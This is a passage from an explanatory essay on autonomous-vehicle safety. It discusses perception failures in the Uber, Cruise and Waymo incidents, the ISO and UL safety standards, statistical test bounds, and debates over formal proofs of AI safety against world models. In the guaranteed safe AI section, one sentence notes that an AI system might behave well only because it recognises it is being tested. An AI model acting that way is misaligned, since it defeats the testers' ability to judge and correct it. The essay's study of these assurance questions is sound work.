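| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

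The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classed her as "pedestrian", and this wrong symbol led to a wrong prediction of her path. The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle's usual goal was to follow its lane, while an object classed as "other" had no goal. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

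This evidence mattered because the car still had room to stop. It was about 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). Uber's software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Even within these limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 m.

The planner first detected no conflict because both predicted paths lay outside the car's lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so, and the software began a one-second pause without braking, called action suppression. Uber had added the pause because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the pause ended, the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

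Removing the pause alone would have made little difference. Even if the brakes had responded at once, the limit on how fast braking could increase would have left an impact speed of roughly 35 mph. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which would have lowered the impact speed to about 23 mph. It also removed the pause and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation with newer software, the car recognised the pedestrian at 88 m and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is evidence that the changes fixed this failure, but the engineers already knew which scene the software had to handle.

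Uber's crash in Tempe happened inside the stated domain. Uber permitted tests there at up to 45 mph, on mapped urban and rural roads other than highways, in any light and in most weather. The road was dry and had street lighting. But NTSB investigators found that the software's design made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The written domain covered these pedestrians because it did not exclude them, but the prediction software effectively left them out. Excluding jaywalkers from the domain would not have helped, since only the perception module could have checked for them. The NTSB told the US Senate that within its domain, the system is responsible for avoiding hazards.

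Uber relied on a human operator for emergencies. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Volvo's own emergency braking could have served as an independent check, but Uber's system switched it off, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's system on.

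### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It then pulled over, dragging her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

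The wrong symbol here was the type of collision. The taxi had hit the woman with its front, but its software classified the event as a side impact. The planner therefore moved the car out of traffic, which would have been sensible after a scrape with another vehicle, but the car should have stayed where it was. Exponent found that a side camera still had the woman's legs in view, but the software neither classified nor tracked her.

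Since August, California's regulators had allowed Cruise to carry paying passengers throughout the city at any hour, so the place and time of the accident were inside the domain. An ODD would not normally list a person trapped under the car as a condition. The accident also exposes a weakness in the usual plan for leaving a domain, which is to pull over. This is meant to reduce risk when something has gone wrong, but its safety depends on what is around and under the car, which the same perception module has to detect. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how they respond after a collision.

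### Gates and chains, 2025

In May 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, recalled the software of 1,212 cars because they could run into chains, gates and similar stationary barriers. The company counted 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. It had updated the software before it filed the recall.

Either of two wrong symbols could cause a collision with a chain. The detector may leave "obstacle_ahead" false because the chain covers so few pixels, or it may detect the chain but assign it a class that the planner treats as passable. In both cases, the planner keeps the vehicle on a path it treats as clear. Collision counts do not show which error occurred, and the remedies differ, since better detection would not stop the planner from routing the vehicle through detected objects that it treats as passable.

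Waymo runs its taxis in areas it has mapped, so the locations of the collisions were presumably inside the domain. Khastgir's taxonomy has an entry for automatic access control, which a developer could use to exclude gates, and a map can mark the permanent ones. Neither would help with a chain that someone hangs across a car park for the evening.

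## What the road-vehicle safety standards require

A car can drive into a chain even when its camera, computer and software all work as their makers built them, because the network wrongly classifies the road as clear. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, addresses faults such as a loose cable, a failed memory chip or a programming mistake. ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to a newer standard, ISO 21448, that a vehicle that relies on sensors can behave dangerously without any such fault, for instance because it cannot perceive its surroundings correctly. ISO considers this especially relevant to systems that use machine learning.

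### Faults and design intent

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Developers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and whether a driver could keep control. The rating determines how much protection they must add. For the braking car, they might need a circuit that detects a memory fault before the fault can hold "obstacle_ahead" at false.

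Whether a detector malfunctions when it misses a mattress depends on what it was designed to do. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning as failure or unintended behaviour "with respect to its design intent". The miss seems to fit this definition if the designers intended the symbol to cover anything the car could hit, but not if they intended only to run the network they had trained. ISO accepts that one could interpret such misses as systematic faults (faults in the design), but treats them separately because they need different remedies.

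*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) explains why the older remedies don't work. ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they find. But if a vehicle must detect any pedestrian within 50 m and locate them to within 1 m, intensive testing will always turn up violations, because no current perception system can do this every time. ISO 26262 also takes the specification of the vehicle's behaviour as given. If the specification doesn't mention potholes, nobody applying the standard has to assess what happens when the car encounters one.

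### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, often an incomplete one, that contributes to dangerous behaviour. For example, a requirement to detect "vehicles, people and animals" omits transparent barriers. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation with the same effect, such as a sensor's short range. A detector that must detect every solid object but misses mattresses has a performance insufficiency.

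An insufficiency can cause harm only when a specific condition of a scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. ISO gives the example of a car on a highway whose emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the performance insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

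| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A stalled lorry at noon on a dry road, which the detector finds | A stalled lorry in low sun on a wet road, after tests have shown that the detector often misses it |
| Unknown | An odd-looking trailer that nobody has tested but the detector would find | A mattress, before anyone has thought of testing one |

Developers who follow ISO 21448 try to discover unknown hazardous scenarios and make the known ones safe, until the remaining risk is acceptable. They do not have to show that no hazardous scenarios are left. ISO describes the scene a vehicle perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth". Developers who follow the standard therefore expect that "obstacle_ahead" will sometimes be false when there is an obstacle, but the planner's theorem assumes that this never happens.

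### Low sun on a wet road

The hypothetical detector from the discussion of operational design domains missed 20% of obstacles when low sun reflected off a wet road. Its developers could apply the ISO 21448 process to this problem as follows.

The hazard is that the car fails to brake for a stationary obstacle. The developers need an acceptance criterion, which ISO suggests they can derive from traffic statistics. Suppose they allow one collision per 100 million km from this cause.

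The glare is the triggering condition. It activates a performance insufficiency, the network's poor accuracy in glare, so "obstacle_ahead" stays false. ISO calls this wrong output an output insufficiency. As a result, the vehicle drives on towards the lorry, which is the hazardous behaviour.

Suppose the car meets a stationary obstacle once every 1,000 km, and 1% of these encounters, or one per 100,000 km, happen in low sun on a wet road. If the car misses 20% of the obstacles in these conditions, it would have a collision every 500,000 km, which is 200 times the permitted rate. To meet the criterion, the miss rate in these conditions must be at most 0.1%.

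The standard's remedies include modifying the system, restricting its use and handing control to a person. Restricting use is practical here because the car can compute the sun's height from the time and its position, and measure how wet the road is with a separate sensor. The developers decide instead to retrain the network and add a radar, so that the symbol is true if either the network or the radar finds an obstacle.

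The developers set a validation target, a test result that would support the claim that the system meets the acceptance criterion. In this example, the target is 3,000 approaches in low sun on wet roads without a miss. If the new system achieves this, and the developers also find the remaining risk from other scenarios acceptable, they can recommend its release. They then monitor it on the road for triggering conditions they overlooked.

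### What 3,000 successes establish

If the true miss rate is p and the approaches are independent, the probability of no misses in n approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05. Then np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so

p ≤ 3/n

With n = 3,000, the bound is 0.1%. A test that tolerates one miss needs about 4,750 approaches to give the same bound.

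To have a 90% chance of passing, the system would need a miss rate of about 0.0035%, nearly thirty times lower than the bound.

Independent trials are also hard to arrange. If the developers approach each of 30 lorries 100 times, and the detector either always finds a given lorry or never does, they have made only 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

The bound applies to one network in one mix of conditions. Retraining produces a different network, and the old approaches do not measure how often the new one misses. A developer may have reasons to think the new version is no worse, but that is a separate argument and needs its own evidence.

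A change of conditions can have the same effect. If a detector misses every mattress but no other obstacle, and mattresses rise from one in 1,000 obstacles to one in 100, its miss rate rises from 0.1% to 1%.

Developers cannot stage scenarios that nobody has thought of, so they can only test for them by driving and seeing what happens. If they allow one collision per 100 million km from all unknown scenarios, they must drive 300 million km without such a collision. At 54 km/h, 100 cars driving day and night would need more than six years, and any change to the network in that time would restart the count.

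Werling and colleagues call this difficulty the "Approval Trap" and propose to avoid it with redundant sensors. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. Werling and colleagues estimate the miss rates as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. These are averages over the plausible rates, so the first is lower than the 95% bound of 3/1000. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 0.000011. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 faultless stops.

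The saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently, which they justify in this first analysis on the grounds that cameras, lidar and radar work differently. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is undetectable by two of the sensors, the true failure rate is at least nine times their estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters has only about a 10% chance of including such a pedestrian. Their full framework analyses dependent failures in a separate step.

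### Safety cases under UL 4600

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires developers to build a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the standard as explicitly non-prescriptive about the design process and safety method. Developers choose their own tests and must justify that choice.

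A safety case for the braking car might divide the claim "the risk of hitting a stationary obstacle is acceptable" into four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible indicator after release |
|---|---|---|
| The planner avoids every obstacle that the symbol reports in time | The machine-checked proof | Collisions after a timely report |
| The car brakes at 5 m/s² or more, within 0.5 s | Track tests | Measured braking and delay |
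| Inside the domain, the symbol is true by 30 m in at least 99.9% of approaches | Miss and false-alarm rates from tests | Late detections per 1,000 approaches |
| The car stops safely if it leaves the domain | Tests of the monitor and the stopping manoeuvre | Kilometres driven outside the domain |

The formal proof supports only the first claim. The third claim is a statistical version of the perception assumption. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the voting draft of UL 4600 required developers to support a claim of acceptable perception with at least the false-negative and false-positive rates, but did not prescribe particular perception tests.

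The standard also covers the effects of incomplete or biased training data, misleading sensor data and inaccurate simulators (UL, 2023). Its lists of "prompt elements" name topics that developers must consider, and UL expects developers to add more. This could help with the mattress, because a reviewer can ask why a topic is missing from the argument.

Developers can exclude a difficult condition from the operational design domain, but they must then argue that the exclusion doesn't create unacceptable risk. In UL's example, the domain excludes snow, but developers must still show in the safety case that the vehicle can stop in its lane when snow falls without being forecast, and that this will happen rarely enough. If the braking car's makers excluded low sun on wet roads, they would likewise have to consider how often their cars would stop in traffic when the sun came out after rain.

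**Safety performance indicators** test the claims after release. Each is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developers have reason to doubt the claim, even if nobody has been hurt. Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres a week and meets 1,000 stationary obstacles. If the third claim is true, late detections should average at most one a week. The probability of six in one week would then be below one in 1,000, if late detections are independent.

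The indicator works only if something else reveals the late detections. The log can show that the network recognised a lorry at 20 m when it should have recognised it at 30 m, but it contains no error if the car drives over debris that no sensor registers. Developers therefore need an independent source, such as a sample of hand-checked recordings, to estimate how many misses the indicator leaves out.

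### From vehicle requirements to training data

A third document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to parts of a vehicle that use AI. In its life cycle, developers derive safety requirements, choose a design, prepare data, test the system and monitor it in use, repeating steps as they find problems. Like UL 4600, it calls for an assurance argument backed by evidence.

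Developers carry out the hazard analysis for the whole vehicle under the other standards, then assign safety requirements to the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the other information they use to refine these requirements, including a definition of the possible inputs, safety analyses, and insufficiencies discovered in operation.

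For the braking car in low sun on a wet road, the vehicle-level criterion led to a maximum miss rate of 0.1% for the symbol. Suppose the radar misses 1% of obstacles in these conditions. If the camera's network and the radar fail independently, the network may miss up to 10%, since 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. This 10% limit becomes a requirement on the network, from which its developers can derive data requirements, such as a minimum number of images with low sun and wet asphalt for each kind of obstacle.

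ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate life cycle for datasets, with safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. The transparent barriers that annotators left unmarked show why both verification and validation are useful. If the data requirement covered only vehicles, people and animals, the dataset could pass verification with the barriers unmarked. Validation should check whether the data suit the car's task, which gives someone a chance to notice the barriers but doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

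The specification also has sections on retraining, revalidation and reapproval, which matter because the 3/n bound does not carry over to a retrained network. Annexes in ISO's August 2024 draft cover unfamiliar data, changes in data distribution, and confidence calibration.

### Editions and approvals in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, but the identical British edition, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is marked "Under Review". UL 4600 is in its third edition, from March 2023, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

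ISO is turning its AI specification, ISO/PAS 8800, into a series of full standards. On 7 October 2026 it registered projects for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements and the life cycle. Work on two technical reports began in June, one of them DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. ISO/PAS 8800 refers to ISO/TS 5083, which has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems and was still a draft in December 2024.

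Werling and colleagues combined and supplemented the ISO standards in a framework that supported the regulatory approval of BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, a much narrower task than driving through a city.

### Proof, argument and acceptable risk

ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, and UL 4600 requires them to argue that it is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for building an argument because, according to ISO, AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk. None of the three requires a proof that a symbol has its intended meaning. Developers may use a formal proof as evidence under any of them, but the link between a symbol and what it represents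 on the road will normally rest on tests and judgement.

This seems reasonable, since nobody knows how to prove the link for a camera on an open road. But it makes the result depend heavily on who judges the argument. Koopman, who helped write UL 4600, and Widen acknowledge that the standard gives whoever writes a safety case latitude to define "safe". UL leaves the level of risk society should accept outside the standard's scope.

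For vehicles without a driver ready to take over at once, ISO 21448 suggests dividing a risk limit for the whole vehicle into limits for its components. Werling and colleagues complain that it is vague about how to do this, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes it has already been done. The calculation that gave the camera's network a 10% limit was easy because it involved one hazard, two sensors and an assumption of independence. Werling and colleagues use simulation to estimate how errors in many components combine. They also object that having separate frameworks for faults and insufficiencies duplicates work and can leave gaps in responsibility. ISO separates them because the two problems need different measures. Werling and colleagues accept this, but reply that much of the development work is the same.

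The standards aim for a "positive risk balance", meaning less overall risk than human driving. Koopman and Widen consider this inadequate as the only criterion, because automated and human driving are hard to compare fairly and a good average can coexist with specific dangerous behaviour. In one of their examples, a driverless taxi was following an articulated bus. The taxi's sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its software tracked the front half and ignored the back half, which the taxi then hit. Even if the taxi's overall accident rate had been lower than a human driver's, its makers would still have had to correct this error.

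## Proofs of safety against a world model

The road-vehicle standards accept tests and judgement, but some AI safety researchers want a proof that a system's effects on the world will be acceptable. They would write a world model, which is a formal description of how the environment behaves, and prove that the system is safe according to that model. Computer scientists and philosophers were already arguing in the 1980s about what such a proof can establish.

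### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, picked up reflections from the rising moon and reported them as a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar's designers had not foreseen these reflections. The people who assessed the report doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York at the time.

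In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) asks whether a proof that a missile-warning program was correct would have prevented it from reporting the moon's echo as missiles, and answers no. Designers write a program in terms of a model, which keeps some features of the world and ignores the rest. A proof relates the program to the model. Logicians have a precise theory of that relation, but Smith held that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world. If the model left out the moon, the program could raise this false alarm and still match its specification.

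His example is a traffic light that uses metal detectors under the road to find waiting vehicles. Bicycles often contain too little metal to trigger the detectors. Engineers might prove that every detected vehicle eventually gets a green light, but the proof would not apply to a cyclist the detectors miss.

Smith also noticed that designers who want a provable specification tend to write it in terms of a system's internal actions. They may prove that the system raises the voltage on a line by 3 volts, when they wanted it to launch a missile only if an attack is real. For the car, they could similarly prove that the planner commands braking whenever "obstacle_ahead" is true.

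The philosopher James Fetzer made a broader attack in 1988. Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, had claimed that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. In a summary that Barwise quotes in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Fetzer replies that people can conclusively verify claims about abstract objects, but a computer is a physical system of causes and effects. He concludes that knowledge of what it will do is empirical and therefore uncertain.

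### Replies from verification researchers

A physical AND gate, a circuit that should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1, does not always behave like the logical function. Bevier, Young and a different Smith replied to Fetzer that the difference is small enough to make his objections unimportant, and that denying any useful link between the gate and the function would make physical science impossible. They aimed for highly accurate prediction rather than mathematical certainty.

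Dobson and Randell criticized verification researchers for overselling their work and Fetzer for treating a proof as an explanation of why a program runs correctly, when it is only evidence that it will. In their view, a proof rules out certain kinds of error, but nobody can prove that a program will execute correctly. Hähnle's *Program and Code* distinguishes the program, a mathematical object with an exact meaning, from the code that creates signals in a machine, and uses this distinction to rebut a well-known claim that verification is impossible.

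Barwise points out that all applied mathematics has this limit. A theorem about a model holds of the world if the model fits, and there is usually no way to prove that it does. People can still have good reasons to believe that a model fits, and he thinks those reasons are unusually strong for computers, because people built them and understand how they work. He uses the term "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of forgetting that a model is different from the thing it models.

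These replies answer Fetzer better than Smith. Manufacturers design a gate around two voltage levels and can measure both, so they have good reason to treat it as a logical function. But nobody designed the features that make a detector output "obstacle_ahead", and the condition this output must match is outside the machine. The blogger egdaylight connects Smith's concern with a later column by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

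### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of methods under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. It has to allow for uncertainty, including uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
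- A verifier produces a proof certificate, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is likely to be inadequate when someone is trying to defeat the safety measures, because an opponent may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. A system might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

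The theorem about the braking car is a small example of the scheme. Its premises about motion, brakes and obstacles form the world model, the absence of collisions is the specification, and a theorem prover is the verifier. Perception affects the result in three places.

A plan that has been verified as safe can still cause a collision if the perception module gets the starting state wrong. Suppose a planner proposes to hold 15 m/s for one more second and then brake, and the perception module estimates that the nearest obstacle is 45.5 m away. The car will travel 15 m in that second and another 30 m while stopping, made up of 7.5 m before the brakes act and 22.5 m of braking at 5 m/s². The verifier therefore certifies the plan with half a metre to spare. If the obstacle is really 41.5 m away, the car has only 19 m left when the brakes act, and it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 5 × 19),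 or about 6 m/s. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because safety also depends on initial conditions that must be inferred from observations.

If the world model contains only vehicles, people and animals, a car that hits a mattress has not violated the specification "never hit an obstacle". The designers could define an obstacle as any solid object more than 10 cm high, but they would have to show that the perception module reports every such object. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* describes this as a lack of meaningful abstractions for verification, because a goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise, while individual pixels have no meaning that a specification could use.

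Suppose engineers use a fleet's recordings to estimate how often different obstacles occur, but the fleet's detector never detects transparent barriers. The resulting world model may give such barriers a probability of zero, and the verifier can then certify a very low risk of collision. Checking the model against new recordings would not reveal the error if the same detector labelled them. A learned simulator can inherit the same gap from its training videos.

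### The critics' case

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, calls the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the two most substantive. Dickson's basic objection, like Smith's, is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and people can apply them to the physical world only through approximate models. He uses automated cars as a test case. Companies have invested heavily in the cars' safety, lives depend on it, and formal methods help to check the software, yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

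Dickson makes a similar point about the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check part of its landing system for design errors, but the proof did not cover the physical landing. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80% of that risk.

The critics' case is strongest in biology. One of the proposal's examples is a machine that makes DNA only after a proof that the risk of harm from the sequence is below a set limit. Dickson replies that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas this proof would need a model of whole human bodies over years. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the talk that presents Hatfield-Dodds's critique, compares the task to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The talk supports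 formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

The difficulty lies in writing the model and measuring the initial conditions, so faster theorem proving would not remove it. The braking car needs a far simpler model because engineers understand its motion well. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the symbols describe the car's situation correctly.

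Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a certificate describes the machine in front of them. Daggitt and colleagues' compiler partly solves this for software by tying a proof to one network file. But this would not reveal that a car's camera had been knocked out of alignment, because the file would be unchanged.

### What each reply still assumes

Proponents have four main replies: a model may over-approximate the world, assurance comes in degrees, monitors can detect when the model is wrong, and the system can then fall back on something safe.

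**Models that over-approximate.** A world model need not be exact if it includes every behaviour of the real system. If track tests put the car's braking between 4.5 and 6 m/s², the designers can assume the lower figure and require 7.5 + 15²/(2 × 4.5) = 32.5 m. Verification researchers have produced useful proofs of this kind about motion, so one commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is too sweeping in calling it risible to claim that such models can be both sound and informative.

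Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. A collision proof can avoid the problem by assuming only that a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to, say, 3 m/s. But the car needs 3.5 seconds to stop, in which time a pedestrian could cover 10.5 m, so it would have to slow down for almost everyone on a pavement. The commenter was also worried about AI systems that manipulate people, which a bound on walking speed doesn't address.

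The perception system may miss an obstacle and set "obstacle_ahead" to false. A model that allows this error at any distance is sound, but the only safe action in it is to stand still. The designers could instead let the car proceed only when lidar has measured the road surface for the next 30 m. They would then have to assume that nothing solid stands wherever the laser reaches the road, but a transparent barrier may let the laser through.

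Dickson wrote that most proponents hope for failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the proposal, because a specification may contain probabilities of harm. A verifier may also provide a weaker assurance than a full formal proof.

This makes the goal more realistic, but it requires a source for the probabilities. For the car that has three chances to detect a stalled lorry, a verifier could certify a collision risk below one in 5,000 if the model treated misses as independent. The true risk would be far higher if one miss made the next more likely. The certificate still depends on the premise that the detector's errors match the model in frequency and pattern, and that premise may also fail in a new environment.

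A monitor compares the model's predictions with sensor measurements. If a car drives toward a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, the distance between them should fall by 7.5 m every half second. If successive estimates are 46 m, 38.5 m and then 45 m, either an estimate is wrong or the obstacle is not stationary, and the car can slow down.

A proof against a world model guarantees safety only if the model's assumptions hold, so it is worth checking them during the drive. The commenter who dismissed over-approximation likes monitoring, but calls it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which would be true if the guarantee were unconditional.

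The monitor helps little, however, when the detector misses a mattress. The model predicts a clear lane and the detector reports one, so the two agree until the collision. Smith suggested that action can help ground a model by showing where it was wrong. In his example, a robot reaches for a wheel assembly on a conveyor belt and uses video or force sensors to check whether it was where the model placed it. But he added that such learning requires the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes. A robot arm can usually try again, but a car that learns about the mattress by hitting it has already violated its specification.

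Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) state in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that some properties depend on physical states no monitor can observe, and that a monitor is valid only if the symbols it receives represent the physical state correctly. A second sensor can help the car, assuming it does not miss the same objects as the camera.

The usual design for a safe fallback is the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system while a monitor checks that conditions remain safe, and if they do not, a simpler, verified controller takes over. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority. The advanced controller can be a large neural network that nobody could verify, because it stays in control only while the monitor's checks pass.

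For the braking car, the verified controller could just apply the brakes. At 15 m/s it has to take over at least 30 m before the obstacle, so something must report the obstacle by then. The architecture removes the need to trust the advanced controller's decisions, but the switching rule now depends on the premise about "obstacle_ahead". The architecture also assumes that braking is safe at that moment, and checking this requires information about the road behind.

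### Work in 2025 and 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, supports research of this kind through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally planned to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check and limit the risks of other AI systems. In early 2025, one supporter of the approach conceded that it had no compelling demonstrations yet, but said that the proposal was less than a year old and that the projects funded by ARIA and others should test it.

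Researchers working on vehicles and robots have mostly had the narrower goal of proving what they can about the symbolic parts and collecting other evidence about the rest. *NeuroStrata* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides perception and planning into three levels each. It proposes using theorem provers and model checkers on the top level, which contains the mission planner and a scene graph, a structured list of objects and their relations. For the lower levels, it proposes testing, run-time monitors and approximate analysis of how errors spread.

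They say this would provide formal guarantees at all three levels, which seems too strong, since tests do not give such guarantees. One of their sample rules is that pedestrians and vehicles must not overlap in the scene graph. A program can check this rule, but a scene graph that omits the mattress still satisfies it. Their early experiment trained networks to turn videos into scene graphs that agree with written descriptions. The networks outperformed earlier methods on three datasets, but the experiment did not test whether a vehicle was safe.

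The 2026 agenda by Zheng and colleagues, which grew out of a Shonan seminar, is a research plan rather than a set of results. Zheng and colleagues describe a "symbolic–physical gap" in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Such a system turns sensor data into symbols, reasons over them, and turns its decisions into physical actions, and it can lose information at each boundary. They add that in open environments the grounding of symbols in observations is often incomplete, and that better perception alone cannot remove the resulting uncertainty.

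One proposal is to make the interface between network and planner much more explicit by specifying each output's units, coordinate system and uncertainty, how long it remains valid, and when it should be "unknown". If the car's lens is covered in mud, for example, "obstacle_ahead" could be unknown instead of false, and the planner would brake. This doesn't help when the network reports with high confidence that a blocked road is clear.

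Engineers can prove some properties of this interface. Suppose the network measures distances from a camera 2 m behind the front bumper, but the planner's theorem assumes they are measured from the bumper. If the software sets "obstacle_ahead" to true at a camera distance of 30 m, the obstacle is only 28 m from the bumper, and the car hits it at about 4.5 m/s. Trying to prove the conversion correct would expose this error, but even a successful proof would not show that the network had measured the 30 m correctly.

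### Conformance testing

Zheng and colleagues propose conformance testing where they cannot prove the grounding. Engineers check whether the behaviour of the whole system meets explicit requirements about objects, distances and events, instead of scoring a network's accuracy on separate images. They concentrate on cases near the limits of a contract, which for the car would include obstacles 29 to 33 m away in the worst light that its operational design domain permits.

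Language models can help write such tests. The agenda describes one system that turns traffic regulations into structured scenarios and another that does the same with accident reports. Accident reports could be particularly useful for the car, because they may mention mattresses and chains that its designers never thought of. Zheng and colleagues treat the models' outputs as proposals that other tools have to check.

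Engineers can respond to a failed test by changing the proof instead of the network. If the detector reported the grey lorry in fog only at 27 m, they could retrain the detector, or weaken the perception assumption to 27 m and lower the car's speed. At 14.1 m/s, the car needs 0.5 × 14.1 + 14.1²/10 ≈ 27 m to stop, so the theorem holds again with the weaker premise. The tests are evidence for that premise but do not prove it, and Zheng and colleagues say the same of any alarm threshold that engineers set from test results.
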